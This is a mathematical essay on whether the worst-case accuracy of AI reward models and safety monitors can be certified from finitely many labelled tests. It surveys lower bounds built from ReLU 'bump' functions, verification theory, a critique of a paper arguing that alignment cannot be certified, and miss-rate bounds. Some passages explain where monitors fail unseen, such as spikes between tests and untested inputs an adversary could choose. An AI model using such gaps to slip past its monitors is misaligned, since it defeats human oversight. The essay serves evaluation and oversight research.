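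For an evaluator, the assumption that the target is a network applies to the reference judgement $f$, since the owner of the component $g$ already has its weights. If another network computes $f$ exactly, the error function $h = g - f$ is a known network minus an unknown one, so recovering $h$ is the same task as recovering $f$. Nobody has shown that a network can compute correct judgement exactly. *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) defends the assumption by arguing that a method that fits networks to data, with no other knowledge of the target, should at least succeed when the target is itself a network.

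### A lower bound for ReLU networks

Each layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants, called biases. Between layers, the network applies an activation function to each number separately. Berner and colleagues study the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$\varrho(t) = \max\{0,t\}.$$

Their model class contains every ReLU network with $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, one output, $L \ge 3$ layers and at most $3d$ neurons in each hidden layer, provided its weights and biases are bounded. In each layer, the weights $w_i$ must satisfy $(\sum_i |w_i|^q)^{1/q} \le c$ for a given number $c$, and the biases must satisfy the same bound. With $q=2$, the squares of the weights sum to at most $c^2$. With $q=\infty$, the condition is only that no weight exceeds $c$ in absolute value.

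Suppose a method recovers every function in this class with a worst-case error of at most $\varepsilon$ from $m$ point samples. Then

$$m \ \ge\ \Big(\frac{\Omega}{32d}\Big)^{d}\varepsilon^{-d}, \qquad
\Omega = \begin{cases} \dfrac{c^L\, d^{\,1-2/q}}{8\cdot 3^{2/q}} & \text{if } q \le 2,\\[2ex] \dfrac{c^L\,(3d)^{(L-1)(1-2/q)}}{48} & \text{if } q \ge 2. \end{cases}$$

For $q=\infty$ and an error of $1/1024$, this becomes

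$$m \ \ge\ 2^d\cdot c^{dL}\cdot (3d)^{d(L-2)}.$$

With $d=15$, $c=2$ and $L=7$, the bound is about $10^{160}$ samples, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. The largest network in this class has only 11,116 weights and biases.

The count is this large partly because functions in the class can take very large values. With weights of 2 in seven layers of 45 neurons, some reach about 12 billion, so an error of $1/1024$ is less than one part in $10^{13}$ of the largest values. A tighter limit on the weights lowers the count considerably, as the figures below show.

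### Bumps built from ReLUs

The proof uses fooling functions again, so Berner and colleagues have to show that a small ReLU network can be large in one small region and exactly zero elsewhere. They begin with one input $x$, a centre $y$ and a half-width $1/M$. Two ReLUs give

$$\tfrac12\,\varrho\big(x-y+\tfrac1M\big) - \varrho(x-y) = \tfrac{1}{2M}\,T(x),$$

where $T$ is zero up to $y-1/M$, climbs to 1 at $y$ and then falls at the same rate, continuing below zero on the far side. With $d$ inputs, they build one such function for each coordinate and combine them with one more ReLU:

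$$\vartheta(x) = \varrho\big(T_1(x_1)+\dots+T_d(x_d)-(d-1)\big).$$

No $T_j$ exceeds 1, so the sum can exceed $d-1$ only if every $T_j$ is positive. This requires every coordinate to lie within $1/M$ of the centre. With $d=2$, $M=10$ and centre $(0.5, 0.5)$, the bump equals 1 at the centre and 0.5 at $(0.55, 0.5)$. At $(0.55, 0.55)$ both terms equal 0.5, so they sum to $d-1=1$ and the bump is zero.

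The construction uses three neurons per coordinate, two for $T_j$ and one for its share of the constant $d-1$, which is why the theorem allows a width of $3d$. The first two layers produce the bump, and the later layers only magnify it. With $q=\infty$, each neuron in a later layer can sum $3d$ equal inputs, each with weight $c$, which multiplies the signal by $3dc$, or 90 in the example. The lower bound therefore grows exponentially with depth.

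For $m$ samples, Berner and colleagues divide the cube into at least $4^d m$ cells, each with room for one bump. With fifteen inputs there are about a billion cells for every sample, so nearly all contain no sample. A bump in an empty cell, the same bump upside down and the zero function all have the same values at every sample. To cover randomised methods, Berner and colleagues choose the cell and the sign of the bump at random, as Bakhvalov did with tents. Choosing the samples adaptively doesn't help. Neither does measuring the function's slope at each sample, because the bump is zero throughout a neighbourhood of every sampled point.

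An evaluator faces the same problem when the component $g$ is far from zero. A network that computes $g$ plus a bump needs only $3d$ extra neurons in each hidden layer. If the possible reference judgements include such networks, $g$ can get a perfect test score whether $f$ equals $g$ or differs from it by a tall bump between the tests.

### The upper bound and the contrast with mean-square error

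Berner and colleagues also prove that the class can be recovered at a cost of the same general form. A limit on the weights of a ReLU network gives a limit on its slope, and a method that samples a grid and uses the nearest value then has a guaranteed error. For networks of width at most $B$, it needs at most

$$m \le C^d \varepsilon^{-d}, \qquad C = \begin{cases} \sqrt d\; c^L & \text{if } q\le 2,\\ d^{\,1-1/q}\, c^L\, B^{(L-1)(1-2/q)} & \text{if } q\ge 2.\end{cases}$$

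The upper and lower bounds depend on $\varepsilon$, $c$ and $L$ in the same way but differ by a factor that depends on $d$ and $q$. This factor is raised to the power $d$, which makes the gap very large. The table gives both bounds for fifteen inputs, seven layers of width up to 45 and an error of $1/1024$.

| Limit on the weights in each layer | At least this many samples | At most this many |
|---|---|---|
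| No weight above 2 | $10^{160}$ | $10^{243}$ |
| Squares sum to at most 4 | $7\times10^{15}$ | $4\times10^{85}$ |
| Squares sum to at most 1 | No useful bound | $10^{54}$ |

In the last row, the lower bound is less than one sample and becomes useful only for errors smaller than about $1/11{,}500$. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that for strongly restricted weights the exponential growth appears only at very small errors, and they suspect that both bounds can be improved.

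Polynomially many samples are enough to make the mean-square error small, because a narrow bump adds little to an average. With fifteen inputs, a bump of height 1 that spans a fifth of each axis has a root mean square of at most 0.000006. Standard learning theory gives a sample count of order $D/\eta^2$ for a mean-square error of $\eta$, where $D$ is the pseudodimension, a measure of how varied the functions in the class are. For ReLU networks, $D$ grows only polynomially with the numbers of weights and layers. Finding the network that fits the samples best may still take an infeasible amount of computation, and the result covers only inputs from the distribution that supplied the samples.

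### What networks can represent and what samples can recover

The theorem of 2022 made explicit an earlier result about rates. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, considered functions that ReLU networks with $n$ weights can approximate to within $n^{-\alpha}$ for every $n$. A large $\alpha$ means that small networks already come very close. If the networks have at most three layers and bounded weights, the best possible uniform error from $m$ samples falls roughly like

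$$m^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}.$$

With $d=10$ and $\alpha=10$, halving the error takes about 7% more weights but 2,048 times as many samples. $\beta$ stays below $1/d$ however large $\alpha$ is. If the depth is unbounded, no positive rate is possible.

Polynomials have no such gap. Functions that polynomials of degree $n$ approximate to within $n^{-\alpha}$ can be recovered at the rate $\alpha/d$, the rate one would expect from the roughly $n^d$ coefficients of such a polynomial. For functions of yes-or-no inputs, *Tight $L_\infty$ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (2026) proves that a deterministic method needs exactly as many noiseless queries as the class has dimensions, and a randomised one needs at least half as many. For polynomials of degree 2 in 100 such inputs, the dimension is 5,051. Networks differ because a few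 weights can place a bump anywhere in the cube, and the samples would have to rule out every possible position.

Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, extended the result to other measures of error. The $L^p$ norm of an error function is the $p$-th root of the average of $|h|^p$. It equals the root mean square for $p=2$ and approaches the worst-case error as $p$ grows. They proved that the rate cannot exceed

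$$\frac1p+\frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\lfloor \ell/2\rfloor},$$

where $\ell$ is the greatest depth allowed. For root-mean-square error the limit is therefore at most $1/2+1/d$, where the 2021 theorem had allowed up to $3/2$. With 100 inputs, no method can guarantee a rate better than 0.51, and the Monte Carlo method already estimates averages at the rate 0.5. The proof places a single bump at random. With probability at least one half, its centre is farther than $\tfrac14 N^{-1/d}$ from all $N$ samples, far enough for a bump of that half-width to go undetected.

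The same paper treats neural operators, which are networks whose input is a whole function, such as the initial temperature at every point of a rod. Because the input has infinitely many dimensions, the term with $1/d$ disappears and the rate is at most $1/p$. In the uniform norm, the guaranteed error does not fall like any power of the number of samples.

### Smooth activations and exact samples

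A ReLU network can be exactly zero throughout one region and large in another, but a network with the S-shaped activation function tanh cannot, because it computes an analytic function, and an analytic function that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. Grohs and Trödler (2026) used this property in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* to prove that, for tanh networks of a fixed architecture with $P$ parameters, almost every choice of $2P+1$ sampling points determines the whole function. An architecture the size of the earlier example has 11,116 parameters, so 22,233 exact samples are enough.

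They also bound the uniform error. Suppose the parameters come from a fixed closed and bounded set that excludes degenerate networks, such as those with two duplicate neurons in a layer. Then a constant $\delta>0$ exists such that any two of these networks $u$ and $v$ satisfy

$$\|u-v\|_\infty \ \le\ \frac{1}{\delta}\,\max_{i}\,|u(x_i)-v(x_i)| .$$

The theorem gives no numerical value for $\delta$, which may be tiny. Consider the tanh network

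$$\tfrac12\big[\tanh(100(x-0.45)) - \tanh(100(x-0.55))\big].$$

The bump is close to 1 at $x=0.5$ and about $10^{-13}$ at $x=0.7$. An exact measurement at 0.7 would reveal it, but a label recorded in steps of 0.01 would be zero.

In *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (2026), the same two mathematicians studied rounded samples. They showed that, under conditions on the architecture, the weights and the rounding, the error in the $L^p$ norm cannot fall faster than $m^{-1/p}$ until the number of samples $m$ reaches a threshold, which can grow exponentially with depth. This bound falls more slowly for larger $p$. The result for exact samples is therefore little help to an evaluator who relies on human labels.

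### Experiments with small targets

Berner and colleagues illustrate the gap between average and worst-case error with a function of one variable,

$$\log(\sin(50x)+2)+\sin(5x).$$

They trained a ReLU network with 22 layers of width 50 on 1,000 random samples. Its mean error was 0.0028 and its worst-case error was 0.19, about 68 times as large. A shortage of samples probably does not explain the large worst-case error. The slope of the target never exceeds about 34, so the method described for the circle would have guaranteed an error of at most 0.017 from 1,000 equally spaced samples. Random samples leave wider gaps, but the experiment is still better evidence about the training procedure than about the limits of the data.

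In a larger experiment, they trained "student" networks to imitate randomly drawn "teacher" networks. The teachers had five layers of width 32, with weights drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. The 8,640 training runs covered one and three input dimensions, 40 teachers, sample sizes from 100 to 100,000, and several student widths, batch sizes and random seeds. The worst-case errors clearly exceeded the average errors, and in one dimension the worst-case errors stopped falling much as the sample size grew. With 100 samples in one dimension, the best training settings left a worst-case error of 0.0027 on the hardest teacher, against a mean error of 0.00024. The largest errors occurred at spikes in the teacher's output that lay between samples.

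In *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, Adcock and Dexter (2020) had earlier compared trained ReLU networks with compressed sensing, a classical method that fits a polynomial with few important terms. They used up to about 1,000 random samples for most target functions, repeated each test 20 times with fresh samples and measured the relative root-mean-square error. Even on extremely smooth functions, the networks rarely achieved more than four correct digits, while compressed sensing reliably reached six or seven. On functions with jumps, the networks achieved some accuracy where compressed sensing failed.

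Adcock and Dexter also proved that a suitable architecture and training procedure can match compressed sensing on analytic functions, essentially by making the network imitate polynomials. The samples therefore contained enough information for a better result than ordinary training achieved. They tested only one type of network and one loss function, and they caution that other choices might do better. Since they measured average error, their results do not show how large the worst errors were.

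A computer can evaluate small synthetic targets almost everywhere. Berner and colleagues checked each student at $2^{24}$ points, nearly 17 million. In three dimensions, this is as many points as a grid with 256 values per axis, so the check can give a good estimate of the worst-case error. In fifteen dimensions, the same number of points would allow only about three values per axis. Experiments of this kind can show that the worst-case error can be much larger than the average error, but they cannot confirm the exponential growth in $d$ by direct measurement. They also do not show how often the errors of a large reward model or monitor contain spikes.

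### Whether the hard networks occur in practice

The lower bound relies on networks that ordinary data and training may never produce, because their weights must be set precisely to cancel everywhere outside one cell. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that each method fails on at least one target, and they leave open whether failure is typical.

Their own experiment supports the objection. For the teachers' architecture in one dimension, the theorem implies that any method using 100 samples has an expected worst-case error of at least 0.21 on some network in the class. The hardest of the 40 random teachers gave an error of 0.0027, roughly 80 times smaller. Random weights evidently produced much easier targets than the worst ones in the class.

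Berner and colleagues also state that knowledge beyond the architecture could remove the barrier. An evaluator who knew that polynomials approximate the target well could fit a polynomial and then write it as a network. They note that this would differ greatly from ordinary deep learning, since most of the weights would be fixed in advance. For a reward model, someone would also have to justify the claim that a simple polynomial describes correct judgement.

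However, hard targets need not be elaborate or steep. Dong and Ma (2023), in *Toward $L_{\infty}$ Recovery of Nonlinear Functions*, point out that uniform recovery from polynomially many samples is already impossible for a single neuron with a bias. Let the inputs be the points at distance 1 from the origin in $d$ dimensions, let $w$ be one of them, and consider

$$\max\{0,\ w\cdot x-\tfrac12\}.$$

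This function has a slope of at most 1 and equals $1/2$ at $x=w$. It is zero outside a cap around $w$ that covers less than $e^{-d/8}$ of the sphere. A neuron is therefore nonzero at a sample only if its $w$ lies in a cap of the same size around that sample. With fewer than $e^{d/8}$ samples, some neuron is zero at every sample. A method that uses only these samples cannot distinguish that neuron from the zero function, so it must be wrong by at least $1/4$ for one of the two. For $d=1{,}000$, $e^{d/8}$ is about $2\times10^{54}$.

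Similar results hold on the cube, where *The recovery of ridge functions on the hypercube* (2019) establishes the curse of dimensionality for some classes of functions that, like a neuron, depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs. A short description and a gentle slope are therefore not enough to exclude the hard cases, and anyone who objects that training avoids them needs evidence about which functions training produces. In certification, the evidence must also cover the reference judgement, which no training procedure produced.

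### Random target functions

Dong and Ma studied a random function instead of the worst function in a class. They drew it from an isotropic Gaussian random field on the sphere, which means that its values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution and that rotating the sphere does not change the probabilities.

A function on the sphere splits into components of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, much as a sound splits into frequencies. The components of degree $k$ form a space whose dimension is

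$$N_k = \binom{d+k-1}{d-1}-\binom{d+k-3}{d-1}.$$

The peak of a high-degree component can be far larger than its root mean square. The ratio can reach $\sqrt{N_k}$, and for $d=100$ and $k=10$, $N_k$ is about $4\times10^{13}$, so the ratio can be about 6.5 million. To reach it, the component's terms must all reinforce one another at a single point, which almost never happens with random coefficients. Dong and Ma proved that, with 99% probability, the ratio for a random component with the same $d$ and $k$ is at most about 1,100.

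Their recovery method fits a polynomial of limited degree to noisy values at random points. The proof first bounds the high-degree part that the polynomial leaves out. They assume that the root mean square of the degree-$k$ component shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $N_k^{-\alpha/2}$, for some $\alpha>0$. Since random components are not spiky, the omitted part is then small at every point. For the low-degree part, the worst-case error is at most a moderate multiple of the root-mean-square error, which ordinary statistical methods can make small. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the method achieves a uniform error of $\varepsilon$ from a number of samples of order

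$$\mathrm{poly}\big(d,\ 1/\varepsilon,\ \ln(1/\delta)\big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The count is polynomial in $d$ for any fixed $\alpha$, but it is large when $\alpha$ is small. For example, $\alpha=0.1$ raises the polynomial to the tenth power.

The decay condition alone is not enough. Dong and Ma found a family of spiky functions that all satisfy it with $\alpha=1$. For $d=100$ and $k=10$, any method with fewer than $4\times10^{13}$ noisy samples has at least a 50% chance of an error of about $1/4$ on some function in the family. They also proved an exponential lower bound for two-layer ReLU networks of unlimited width with bounded weights, but with 100 inputs it applies only to errors below about $6\times10^{-7}$.

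The positive result covers every input, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the input after seeing the fitted function. The probability $\delta$ is over the draw of the function and the samples. Unlike a guarantee for every function in a class, Dong and Ma's guarantee allows the method to fail on a small share of targets. If someone chose the target deliberately, or if a process favoured spiky functions, the 99% figure would no longer apply. One cannot tell from the samples whether this has happened, because a function with an undetected spike can produce the same sample values as a typical one.

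To use this result, an evaluator must therefore argue that the unknown function resembles a draw from the field. Isotropy is a strong assumption because it makes large errors equally likely in every direction. An evaluator who knows that errors concentrate in particular categories, as they did for the fine-tuned monitor described earlier, has reason to doubt that the error function came from an isotropic distribution.

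## Theorems on testing an implementation against a specification

The recovery theorems give the number of samples needed to reconstruct an unknown function. A developer who already has a reward model or a monitor wants only a yes-or-no answer about whether it is accurate enough. For functions known only from samples, checking an answer can be harder than computing one, unlike in Sudoku, where checking a finished grid is much quicker than solving the puzzle.

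### Checking a proposed answer

Henryk Woźniakowski, in *Complexity of verification and computation for IBC problems* (1992), posed the problem of checking a proposed answer $g$ to a numerical question about an unknown function $f$. A verifier must decide from samples of $f$ whether $g$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true answer. In the worst-case setting, the verifier must be right for every $f$ in the model class and every $g$.

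A survey by Traub and Woźniakowski, included in Traub's *Can We Break Intractability Using Randomization or the Average Case Setting?* (1994), gives a case where computing is easy but verifying is impossible. The problem is to find the average of an unknown function on an interval of length 1, given that its slope is at most 1. With $n$ well-placed samples, one can compute the average to within $1/(4n)$, so three samples are enough for an error of 0.1.

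Now suppose that the proposed answer is 0.5, the tolerance is 0.1 and every sample returns 0.6. If the function is 0.6 everywhere, its average is 0.6 and the right verdict is "yes", but if it rises slightly between the samples, its average exceeds 0.6 and the right verdict is "no". With 1,000 samples the average could still be as high as 0.60025. More samples reduce this possible excess but never eliminate it, so no finite number of samples can determine the verdict.

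The same applies when the proposed answer is a component and the unknown function is the reference judgement. If every label differs from the component's output by exactly the permitted error, an evaluator cannot tell from the labels whether the error is slightly larger somewhere else. But if the labels agree closely with the component, a slope limit may be enough to justify a "yes". The theorem rules out a verifier that always reaches the right verdict, but an evaluator may accept one that sometimes returns "inconclusive".

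Novak and Woźniakowski made room for this in *Relaxed verification for continuous problems* (1992). They chose a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and required these verdicts:

- "yes" if the proposed answer is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth;
- "no" if it is off by more than $(1+\alpha)\varepsilon$;
- either verdict in between.

For any positive $\alpha$, a finite number of samples is enough. In the example, $\alpha=0.1$ means that errors between 0.10 and 0.11 may get either verdict. Fifty samples confine the average to a range of width 0.01, too narrow to contain both a case where the verdict must be "yes" and one where it must be "no". With $\alpha=0.01$, 500 samples are needed. Traub reports that, in general, relaxed verification takes about as much work as computing the answer to within $\varepsilon\alpha^q$, where $q$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the problem. In this example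 $q=1$.

Woźniakowski's other relaxation was to put a probability distribution on the unknown functions and let the verifier be wrong with probability at most $\delta$. The hard functions are those close to the boundary between "yes" and "no", and the verifier must classify more of them correctly as $\delta$ shrinks. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on how $\delta$ compares with $\varepsilon$, and verification can still be exponentially harder than computation.

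### Testing a program on all its inputs

Verification concerns one answer to one problem. A program must give good answers on all its inputs, and Lee and Woźniakowski (1995), in *Testing linear operators*, studied how to test one. They compare an implementation $A$ with a specification $S$. Both are linear operators, which means that doubling an input doubles the output and that the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. Many audio filters work this way. The implementation conforms if

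$$\|Sf - Af\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every valid input } f,$$

and the tester knows in advance a limit $K$ on the norm of $S-A$, so the error is at most $K$ times the size of the input.

Lee and Woźniakowski proved that finitely many tests are in general inconclusive, both in the worst case and on average. A small example shows why. Let an input be a sound with harmonics of strength $f_1, f_2, f_3,\dots$, and call it valid if $\sum_j j^2 f_j^2 \le 1$, so that harmonic $j$ has strength at most $1/j$. Let the output be a single number. The error is then $\sum_j d_j f_j$ for some unknown numbers $d_j$ with $\sum_j d_j^2 \le K^2$, and its largest value over all valid inputs is

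$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (d_j/j)^2}.$$

Playing harmonic $j$ alone at full strength gives an error of $d_j/j$, one term of this sum. Suppose that $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first test gives an error of exactly 0.1, and all later tests give zero. The implementation then conforms if and only if all the untested terms are zero, and infinitely many terms remain untested after any finite number of tests. Averaging over random inputs does not help, because the mean-square error in this example is also a sum of infinitely many terms.

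The tester can still make guesses that are eventually right. After each test, the tester guesses "does not conform" if the terms seen so far give more than $\varepsilon$, and "conforms" otherwise. If the implementation conforms, every guess is correct. If it doesn't, the running total eventually passes $\varepsilon$, and every guess from then on is correct. Lee and Woźniakowski proved that for any $K$ there is a procedure that makes only finitely many wrong guesses. In the example, a guess of "does not conform" is final, but the tester can never be sure that a guess of "conforms" is right.

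Relaxing the error bound makes finite testing conclusive even in the worst case, a property that Lee and Woźniakowski call weak conformance. In the example, let $K=1$ and allow either verdict when the largest error is between 0.10 and 0.11. After 21 tests, the squares of the unseen terms sum to at most $1/22^2$, or about 0.0021. If the observed terms give an error of at most 0.1, the largest error is at most 0.11. If they give more than 0.1, the implementation has already failed. Lee and Woźniakowski also show that the best tests depend only on the set of valid inputs and lie on its boundary. The 21 full-strength harmonics have both properties, so a tester could use them for every implementation.

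So few tests are enough because of linearity, which means that one test of a harmonic at full strength determines the result at every strength. A reward model lacks this property, so a good score for one answer does not determine the score of a longer answer that contains it.

### Leaving out a small set of inputs

*Testing linear operators* requires a small error on every valid input or on average. *A probabilistic analysis of linear operator testing* (2001) changes the requirement. Inputs now follow a Gaussian distribution, cut off outside a ball of radius $q$, and the tester chooses a tolerance $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The task is to establish one of two statements:

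- some input in the ball has an error above $\varepsilon$;
- the inputs with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ have probability at least $1-\beta$.

Finite testing is now always conclusive. Both statements hold for an implementation that fails only on rare inputs, so either answer is correct near the boundary where the earlier testers failed.

The best tests use the eigenvectors of the distribution's covariance operator, which are the directions in which inputs vary independently. In the harmonic example, suppose the strengths are independent, with mean zero and variance $1/j^2$, and there is no cut-off. Inputs can then be arbitrarily large, so any nonzero test result proves that some input has an error above 0.1. If $K=1$ and tests on the first 25 harmonics all give zero, the error on a random input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of at most $1/26$, and it exceeds 0.1 with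 a probability below 1%. For a tolerance of one in a million, 48 tests are enough. *A probabilistic analysis of linear operator testing* proves that the number of tests depends this weakly on $\beta$ whenever there is no cut-off. The dependence is stronger when there is a cut-off.

The rare inputs this certificate leaves out may matter most for safety. An adversary who knows which harmonics went untested can choose an input made only of those harmonics.

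### The largest observed error plus K·r

A certificate for every input, without linearity, needs some other link between tested and untested inputs. The simplest is a slope limit. Suppose that the error function $h$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance and that every input lies within distance $r$ of some test point. Take any input $x$ and let $x_i$ be a test point within $r$ of it. Then

$$|h(x)| \ \le\ |h(x_i)| + |h(x)-h(x_i)| \ \le\ |h(x_i)| + K r ,$$

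and since this holds for every $x$,

$$\|h\|_\infty \ \le\ \max_i |h(x_i)| + K r .$$

For example, suppose each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance between two inputs is the larger of their two coordinate differences. An evaluator divides the square into a 10 × 10 grid and gets a label at the centre of each cell, so $r=0.05$. If the largest observed error is 0.03 and $K=2$, the worst-case error is at most $0.03+2\times0.05=0.13$.

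This is the best possible bound if the measured error is 0.03 at all 100 tests, because the error could rise at the permitted slope between them. If the measured error is 0.03 at one test away from the edge and zero at the others, the bound drops to 0.115, because the error near that test must be consistent with the zeros at neighboring tests. If the labels may be wrong by up to 0.02, the evaluator must add 0.02 to the bound.

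More tests reduce only the second term. To certify a bound of 0.05 with the same largest observed error, the evaluator needs $r=0.01$, which takes 2,500 labels. With ten variables instead of two, the same spacing would take about $10^{17}$ labels. Further tests cannot bring the bound below 0.03, because the component has already made an error of that size.

This scheme works poorly for a yes-or-no monitor, because the monitor's error can only jump between −1, 0 and +1. If distance is the number of edits between two texts, an untested text is at least one edit from any tested one, so certifying it from a correct neighbour requires $K<1$. But then no single edit could change the error, and since a series of edits connects any two texts, one correct verdict would prove that the monitor is always correct. Nobody would accept $K<1$ as an assumption. A developer could instead try to certify the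 score that the monitor computes before applying its threshold, if a graded reference judgement exists for comparison.

### Where K comes from

Here $K=a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the slope limits introduced earlier for the component and the reference judgement. Suppose that in the grid example an analyst computes $a=1.5$ from the weights and the evaluator assumes $b=0.5$. If the reference judgement changes by as much as 5 per unit somewhere, $K$ should be 6.5 and the tests guarantee only 0.355.

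The tests can show that $K$ is too small, but not that it is large enough. If two test points 0.1 apart have errors of +0.03 and −0.03, then $h$ has a slope of at least 0.6 somewhere between them. But even a hundred errors of zero are consistent with every value of $K$. The evaluator therefore has to justify $b$ with an argument about the subject matter, for example that experts' scores for a medical answer should change little when the stated dose changes by 1%.

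Participants at a 1991 seminar discussed this difficulty as "The Big F Problem", meaning that the set of possible functions is often unknown (*Algorithms and Complexity for Continuous Problems*, seminar report edited by Novak, Traub and Wozniakowski, 1991). They proposed looking for methods that are almost optimal under several different assumptions. The grid certificate partly does this, since its test points don't depend on $K$. The evaluator can publish the bound as $0.03+0.05K$ and let each reader use the value of $K$ they find credible.

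### One sample can refute a certificate

Refuting a claim about worst-case error requires no slope limit. If the claim is that the error never exceeds 0.13, a single input with an error of 0.4 refutes it for any model class, assuming only that the input's label is correct. Confirming the counterexample requires one label, although finding it may take a long search.

Such a counterexample disproves the slope assumption as well as the stated error bound. In the grid example, the nearest test point is at most 0.05 away and had an error of at most 0.03. The error function must therefore rise by at least 0.37 over that distance, a slope of 7.4 or more. The assumption $K=2$ is false, so the certificate no longer supports any claim about the untested inputs. Repairing the component at that one input would not restore the certificate, because the evaluator would still need a new argument for a slope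 limit.

By contrast, if red-teamers try 10,000 inputs and find no error above 0.13, they have shown only that the error is at most 0.13 on those inputs. To certify a bound on the remaining inputs, they also need a value of $K$ and a distance $r$ that covers those inputs.

### Agarwal's argument that no certificate is possible

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that nobody can formally certify an AI system's alignment over an open-ended set of inputs. In the paper, a verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it finishes in time polynomial in the number of parameters. Agarwal concludes that no verifier has all three properties. One argument relies on the computational hardness of verifying neural networks, and the other is statistical and resembles the fooling-function proofs.

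In the statistical argument, a tractable verifier has time to query the system on only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that give the same outputs on all of them but have different alignment scores. If one is aligned and the other misaligned, the verifier gets the same answers from both and must give both the same verdict. A sound verifier rejects the misaligned system, so it also rejects the aligned one and is therefore not complete.

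The proof does not match the definition of a verifier. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system $f_\theta$ and measures its running time in terms of the size of the parameter list $\theta$. But the proof assumes the verifier can only query the system. Two systems that agree on every queried input can still have different weights, so a verifier that reads the weights can give them different verdicts.

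In the paper's example, each system has one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 when its input $x$ is greater than $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if $\theta\le0.05$. Agarwal compares the systems with $\theta=0.04$ and $\theta=0.06$, which differ only at inputs between those two values, and states that no finite verifier can distinguish them because all the queries might fall elsewhere. But a verifier that has the parameter can compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast for this family of systems.

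Even a verifier restricted to queries can separate the two systems. The definition of alignment specifies the boundary, so the verifier can query $x=0.05$, where the system with $\theta=0.04$ outputs 1 and the one with $\theta=0.06$ outputs 0. If the verifier certifies exactly the systems that output 1 at this input, it never certifies a misaligned system, and the only aligned system it rejects is the one with $\theta=0.05$. If alignment were defined as $\theta<0.05$, this one query would decide every case.

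Agarwal also gives a numerical bound for this family: with $n$ queries, a sound verifier must wrongly reject a range of aligned systems of width at least $1/(2(n+1))$. The proof fixes the queries first and then puts the alignment boundary in the middle of the widest gap between them. This could describe a benchmark built before the safety requirement existed, but not a verifier built for a known requirement. The bound also fails for adaptive queries. With the halving method described earlier, nine queries confine $\theta$ to a range of width $1/512$, or about 0.002, wherever the boundary is, while the bound for nine queries is 0.05.

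Another gap is that the proof needs one system on each side of the pass mark, but the assumption about pairs only provides two systems with different alignment scores. Scores of 0.97 and 0.99 differ, but both systems are aligned if the pass mark is 0.95. Similarly, in the grid example, all error functions that fit the 100 tests and obey the slope limit have a worst-case error of at most 0.13, so they all meet a requirement of 0.2 even though they differ. The grid certificate covers infinitely many untested inputs because it combines the tests with an assumption about slope. This counters Agarwal's argument that if finite observations could certify alignment, alignment would amount to passing tests.

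Agarwal also claims that the statistical argument would hold even if P equalled NP, meaning that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. But in that case, a program that reads the weights could quickly decide, without error, whether a ReLU network ever breaks a simple rule about its outputs. The statistical theorem therefore can't cover verifiers that read weights unless P differs from NP, which counting queries does not prove. For these verifiers, the impossibility has to depend on the hardness argument alone.

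The paper's experiment uses a verifier of this kind. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 on a square region, then applied interval bound propagation, which passes whole ranges of inputs through the network to calculate a guaranteed lower limit on the output. The method certified all of the infinitely many inputs in a box covering 49% of the region, but was inconclusive for the next box, which covered 64%. For the full region, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this shortfall as the gap predicted by the statistical theorem, but the method makes no queries, and its ranges become looser as the box grows. An exact check of this network would be easy because the 32 hidden neurons cut the square into at most 529 pieces, and the output is linear on each piece, so its minimum there lies at a corner.

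A narrower result holds despite these objections. Suppose a verifier can only query a system, and for any finite set of queries, the class of possible systems contains an acceptable and an unacceptable system that give the same answers. Then no sound verifier can accept every acceptable system. The ReLU bumps of Berner and colleagues provide such pairs.

For reward models and monitors, this restriction to queries applies to the reference judgement, because it has no weights to read. Agarwal makes a similar point about statistical assurance, noting that developers lack the true alignment score and have to measure systems against proxies. So the surviving argument applies to the error function $h$ whenever the possible reference judgements include one that agrees with the component everywhere and one that departs from it sharply between the labelled inputs. A developer who can justify a slope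 limit for correct judgement can rule out these sharp departures.

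## Statistical tests that bound how often a component fails

A developer who cannot justify a slope limit for correct judgement can still use random tests to bound how often a component fails on inputs from a stated distribution. The number of tests needed does not grow with the number of input variables. However, the bound does not support claims about any particular input or about a different distribution.

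### No failures in n tests

Suppose an evaluator has a large stock of attack transcripts, each containing misbehaviour that a monitor should flag. Let $p$ be the monitor's miss rate on this stock. If the evaluator draws $n$ transcripts independently, the monitor catches all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.1\%$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this is about 5%, and it falls as $p$ rises. So if the evaluator certifies "a miss rate of at most 0.1%" after 3,000 tests without a miss, a monitor with a higher miss rate will receive the certificate less than 5% of the time.

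For other numbers of tests, we solve $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

$$p \;=\; 1-0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln 20}{n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}.$$

The derivation uses only the probability of a miss on a random transcript, so it doesn't require a distance between inputs, a model class or access to the monitor's weights. Guaranteeing a worst-case error of 0.1 for a Lipschitz function of 100 variables took $5^{100}$ samples, while 3,000 tests without a miss bound the miss rate by 0.1% for any number of variables.

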